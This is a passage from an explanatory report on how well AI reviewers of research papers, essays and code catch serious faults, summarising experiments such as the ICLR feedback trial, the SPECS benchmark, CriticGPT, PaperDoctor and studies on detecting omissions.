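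The method may also have missed the most thorough revisions. PEER didn't record who its users were, so the researchers treated two submissions as versions of the same text if their wording was similar enough. If a student rewrote an essay from scratch in response to a comment about its argument, they would have counted the rewrite as a new essay.

Bühler and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 459 German school students were all told to revise, but only some received feedback from GPT-3.5. Those who did improved their revisions by 0.19 standard deviations more than those who received none. Even with feedback, being told to revise may not be enough to make students respond. In a larger study of 14,236 students, 48 per cent made no changes after getting AI feedback and a prompt to revise.

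### Clearer reviews of the same flaws

Unlike PEER, the ICLR experiment had a control group. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's nearly 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. Of the referees who received it, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. Referees adopted 17.7 per cent of all the suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. But the sample included only reviews whose referees had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so the result shows how much the feedback can help referees who accept most of it, not its average effect. Reviews that referees updated after feedback also grew by about 80 words, which may have made them seem more informative.

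The system had instructions to improve the referee's existing points and not to suggest new ones. One referee had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. That is a better question, but the system would not have alerted a referee who had missed a fatal error in the paper. The feedback did not significantly change how many papers the conference accepted.

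### When acceptance becomes the target

Companies that make AI reviewers can easily count how often people act on a comment, but using that number to improve the product can favour minor comments, because small fixes take little effort to accept. Suppose a reviewer makes 16 comments on minor faults and 4 on serious ones, and the author acts on 12 of the minor ones and 1 of the serious ones. The acceptance rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. If the reviewer stops mentioning serious faults, the rate rises to 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, even though the author no longer learns about any of the serious faults.

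An AI code reviewer used at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, shows how this could happen. The tool, described in *BitsAI-CR* (2025), follows 219 rules. The developers chose some of them because programmers often accepted similar warnings from older software. Each week, the developers check how often programmers change the lines that each rule flags. If a rule is accurate but programmers rarely change the code, the developers may remove it. After they began removing weak rules, the share of comments in one programming language that were followed by a code change rose from about 20 to 26.7 per cent.

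The developers give a trivial example of an accurate but unwelcome comment. The tool objected that a programmer had written the number 100 directly into the code instead of naming it, and the programmer clicked "dislike". Removing the rule behind that comment would make the reviews more useful. But a rule about a security risk that takes weeks to fix could also get a low score, and the developers would need another measure to know it was worth keeping.

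Tuning a tool to get more of its comments accepted could therefore push it toward either surface polish or substantive critique. Programmers find nitpicks annoying, and in a survey of 137 ByteDance users, 17 complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 15 about incorrect ones. People will also do a lot of work if a comment convinces them. In the STOC and ICML pilots, authors spent hours repairing proofs.

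The incentive to drop design comments may also be weak. Even if all 361 remaining Atlassian comments were about design, removing them would have raised the overall resolution rate only from about 39 to 40 per cent. The effect would be larger for a tool that made more design comments or whose developers repeatedly removed unpopular rules.

Nobody has yet shown that tuning a tool to acceptance makes it worse at reporting serious faults, though this is a reasonable inference from how much effort different fixes take. The ByteDance team didn't publish detection rates for serious faults before and after removing rules, and the Atlassian and GitHub studies didn't follow a tool while its makers tuned it.

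Counting accepted suggestions can mislead developers even if the tool never changes. In the Kenyan experiment, a developer who did this would have recorded each price cut as a success, although the weaker businesses did worse with the adviser.

Some developers select comments by importance instead, as Lu and colleagues did at Kuaishou. Programmers are then more likely to see a comment about a rare but serious fault, provided the model can recognise it as serious. The Kuaishou team could also count the known bugs the system missed, which an acceptance rate leaves out because it covers only the comments the tool made.

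## Why do AI reviewers miss or bury serious faults, and what helps?

AI reviewers find more of the serious faults when their instructions divide the review into narrower questions. This remedy has the best experimental support. Experiments also show that models are poor at noticing what a document leaves out, and that making them list the expected contents first partly corrects this. There is much less evidence that training on human ratings makes models favour polish. Limiting the number of comments makes a review easier to read, but the systems that do so report fewer of the known faults.

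### A vague request

The prompt "review this paper" doesn't tell a model what to check or how thoroughly. Liu and Shah (2023) concluded from a pilot study, reported in *ReviewerGPT?*, that GPT-4 does better with specific questions.

They then wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and had GPT-4 check each paper nine times using three prompts. It found the error at least once in 7 of the papers, but it also called some correct claims false. All three prompts asked about errors, so only the pilot compares a specific request with a general one. Alharbi's later experiment is a cleaner test because it kept the same models and added a single sentence about cross-checking. The detection rate nearly doubled.

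The review system that Biswas and colleagues built for the AAAI-26 conference goes further and gives each part of the review its own stage:

1. **Story:** whether the paper addresses a real gap and its evidence supports the main contribution
2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher could easily follow the paper
3. **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data, measures and statistics are adequate
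4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right
5. **Significance:** how the work compares with closely related published papers

The model can run Python code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. Each stage receives the findings of the earlier ones. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revises it.

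To test the system, the researchers created a benchmark called SPECS. They had an AI model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. They then ran both the full system and a single review prompt on every copy.

| Type of planted error | Errors | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
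| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found more errors of every type than the single prompt did. The gain was 32 percentage points for story errors, the largest of any type, but only 15 points for presentation errors, so the extra stages helped find much more than writing problems.

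Significance errors had the lowest detection rate. The significance stage identified 82, but the final review included only 69, so at least 13 were lost between the two. The self-critique may have removed some, since a doubt about a paper's importance is harder to support than an objection to an equation, but Biswas and colleagues don't report at which step the errors were lost.

Some of the planted errors may not have deserved a mention. Two people examined 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a peer review should identify. Only 3 of the 7 significance errors and 3 of the 7 presentation errors in that sample met this standard.

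SPECS is good experimental evidence for the system as a whole, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from asking narrower questions, because the full system also does more computation and has tools for running code and searching the web. The planted errors also fall into the same five categories as the stages, and ordinary faults may not fit them.

The benchmark doesn't measure false positives either. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, a short checklist increased both detection and false alarms. People at AAAI-26 thought the staged reviews gave too much weight to minor issues.

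### Training on human ratings

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater can easily see that a review is clear and detailed, but has to know the work well to see that the review omits a fatal fault. Training could therefore reward reviews that only look thorough. This explanation is still conjecture for AI reviews of essays and papers. It fits ProReviewer's tendency to leave out errors it had already recorded, but Fang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of training ProReviewer to match human scores.

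An experiment on code shows how much depends on what the raters know. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.
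2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, omitted any serious problem, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and gave an overall rating.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they could tell whether a critique had caught the bugs. When the researchers trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code, the critics did much worse in automated tests. Raters had also agreed less with one another about these critiques, and the researchers suspect that this disagreement made the reward model worse.

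CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT, but far more than the contractors. ChatGPT was also trained on human ratings, so we can't tell from this comparison how a model without such training would review.

The researchers then used a search to control the length of the critiques. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

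Score = predicted rating + *b* × number of passages commented on

Suppose one critique comments on 2 passages and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while another comments on 5 and has a predicted rating of 0.4. The first scores higher if *b* is 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the second scores higher if *b* is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6).

Raising *b* produced more comprehensive critiques, but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. However, the test used short code and didn't include faults spread across several files.

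A more recent approach is to train a second model to check a reviewer's comments. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) contains 1,199 code review comments, 435 of which experts confirmed to be untrustworthy. Sentinel, a model trained to look for evidence in the project's code, judged 76.6 per cent of the test comments correctly, compared with 56.8 per cent for the same model before this training. A judge that accepted every comment would probably score about 64 per cent, the share of trustworthy comments in the whole collection. Filtering comments with Sentinel would remove many false alarms but also some correct comments, and the published accuracy doesn't show how serious the faults described in those correct comments would be.

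### Faults outside the text

In all six papers where GPT-4 missed Liu and Shah's planted error, the text didn't include a complete proof of the false claim. GPT-4 couldn't have found a faulty step, so it would have needed to know from elsewhere that the claim was wrong. An AI reviewing the shop's student discount has the same problem if it can't see the invoice code.

A model may even praise a faulty statement that it hasn't checked. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. One file mentioned an old "services" directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, but the coding agent OpenCode praised the file for using the correct folders instead of the old one. Listing the project's directories would have exposed the mistake.

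In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54 per cent said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer more material, and 46 per cent had given AI reviewers access to code or documentation, but the survey does not show whether this helped.

Giving AI reviewers extra material has had mixed results in experiments. At Kuaishou, information about related functions helped some models and hurt others. In the tests on astrophysics and machine learning papers, Claude Code could have opened the cited papers but never did.

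Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperDoctor*, describe a system that makes such checks a fixed part of the review. It works at three levels:

1. **Surface screening** looks for problems in the writing, figures and references, and lists the paper's claims.
2. **Claim verification** compares each claim with the relevant evidence, such as the code, earlier research or the mathematical derivation. It also checks whether the experiments are adequate.
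3. **Experimental reproduction** reruns selected experiments, with priority for the most important, after the author approves the plan.

One paper stated that its training method replayed earlier examples every 10 steps, but by default the code replayed them at every step. A reviewer with only the paper could not have noticed the mismatch.

Rerunning experiments is a less reliable way to find faults. Across 40 papers with released code and data, PaperDoctor planned an average of 14.5 reruns per paper and started 7.7. For papers that ICML had selected for special presentation, 132 reruns started but only 19 reproduced the reported result. PaperDoctor labels a rerun an "error" if the program fails or the numbers don't match, so many of these errors may come from missing instructions or an unsuitable computer. Lin and colleagues don't report how many were faults in the papers, so the false-positive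 rate is unknown.

### Faults that leave no trace

A missing control group or trading licence is harder to notice than a wrong number, because there is no sentence to object to. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 on a scale where 100 means naming every missing line and no others. When the documents were code changes, no model scored above 40, but the three models also tested on finding added lines in them scored at least 86 on that task.

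Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because their attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and missing text can't be related to anything. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7 per cent on average, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. A reviewer can't use this remedy, because they would have to find the omission before they could mark it.

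*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic task, in which a model compares a doctor's note with a transcript of the consultation. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, then tried eight simple ways of asking a model to assess a note. The model rated the flawed copy below the original in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

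The next table shows the model's results when it had to judge one note at a time. False alarms are the share of notes without a planted fault that the model flagged.

| Instructions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also say whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score both qualities eight times and combine the scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
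| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt, with extra reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking whether anything was missing mostly made the model flag more notes, including complete ones. Listing the facts first gave the model specific questions to answer, such as whether the note mentions the patient's allergy. The two methods that did this found far more omissions than the simple scoring method, with similar or fewer false alarms. But even the better one missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions, and neither could reliably detect a missing entry when the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere. The researchers set the cut-offs for these two methods after the main experiment, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

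*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on correct lists, the detection rate for missing answers was not clearly above zero.

These experiments provide strong evidence that omissions are a particular weakness, at least for the models and settings tested. I'm less certain that a list would help as much with an essay or plan. Fox and colleagues had a transcript that established what the note should contain, but the coffee kiosk owner has no equivalent. The owner could ask a model to list everything a kiosk needs before it opens, then check the plan for each item. The list would probably include a trading licence but not the station's new entrance.

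A research paper's own claims supply part of the list of things to check, because each claim should have evidence behind it. PaperDoctor's check of experimental design goes through the paper's claims and looks for missing or inadequate experiments. When authors assessed 539 of the problems this check raised in their own drafts, they accepted 81 per cent as real.

### When extra comments cost nothing

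Unlike a human reviewer, a model can add more comments in little extra time, but the author still has to read them all. McAleese and colleagues found with CriticGPT that longer reviews catch more faults, so a developer judged only on detection has little reason to shorten them.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with research papers. GPT-5.5 detected 59.8 per cent of planted errors when given a single prompt and 71.6 per cent when used in OpenAIReview, a system that checks a paper passage by passage. OpenAIReview averaged 19 comments per conference paper in a related test. Reviewer3, a commercial system that gives only a few high-priority comments, found 26.5 per cent of the planted errors.

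This comparison is correlational, because Reviewer3's makers don't disclose its model and the systems differ in more than length. The benchmark also counts every planted error equally, so Reviewer3 could have reported the most important errors and still scored low for leaving out the rest.

Figures for code reviewers show what longer reviews can cost. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with two general coding agents:

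| Reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that match a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| OpenCodeReview with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |

A programmer using the first reviewer would read about 13 comments for each one that matches a known problem, though some of the others may also be correct. A reviewer can also find fewer problems without being much more precise, as Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 did in the table.

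*CR-Bench* (2026) discourages long reviews by comparing the number of useful comments with the number that are wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. Valid suggestions count as useful, as do comments that identify bugs, so a reviewer can score well without finding the bug.

A limit on the number of comments does less harm if the reviewer puts serious faults first. In the earlier example, a limit of five would have hidden three of the four serious faults that Reviewer B reported. If B had ranked its comments by importance, the same limit would have kept all four and removed nearly all the minor comments.

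*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a system that works this way. It gives each problematic region of code a severity level, sorts the regions and shows only the top few. The study argues that existing AI reviewers put too much weight on style. But its test excludes faults that a reviewer can't detect from the changed lines alone, so it can't show whether Spotlight would give a high rank to a fault like the one in the shop's invoices.

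Ranking also requires labels that measure importance, and many labels don't. CodeRabbit labels its comments "potential issue", "refactor suggestion" or "nitpick", and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) does not treat these as a severity scale. A suggestion to reorganise code could matter more than a small bug.

PaperDoctor's labels show how this can mislead an author. It marks a finding as an "error" when it is confident and a "warning" when it is unsure. It therefore labels a typo as an error, and a mismatch between the training method in the paper and the one in the code as a warning. An author who read only the errors would correct the typo and might publish the wrong method. Authors also rejected 25 per cent of the errors and 18 per cent of the warnings, so the labels didn't predict which findings they would accept.

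Models can grade importance more consistently if they have written criteria. In Fox and colleagues' work, two models graded missing medical facts without written criteria and barely agreed, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with written criteria scored 0.66. The pairs of models and the sets of facts also differed, so the criteria may not explain all of the improvement. Consistent grades could still be wrong, but a doctor and an independent clinician each graded a set of these facts, and neither ever differed from the models by more than one grade.

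Separating surface comments from deeper ones is simpler than ranking every comment. Lin and colleagues asked researchers to judge 1,299 of PaperDoctor's findings on 30 of their own unfinished papers, about 43 per paper. The researchers rejected 27 per cent of the findings from surface screening and 11 per cent of those from the deeper checks. They accepted only 42 per cent of the comments on figures, partly because the model misread crowded images and partly because figure design is a matter of taste.

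An author who skipped PaperDoctor's surface screening would therefore have had less to read and a smaller share of comments to reject. This evidence is observational, and authors can be wrong about their own papers. Removing trivial comments also would not eliminate most of the comments that people dislike. Nguyen and colleagues examined 283 comments that OpenAIReview users had voted down and classed 17 per cent as trivial nitpicks and 39 per cent as false positives.
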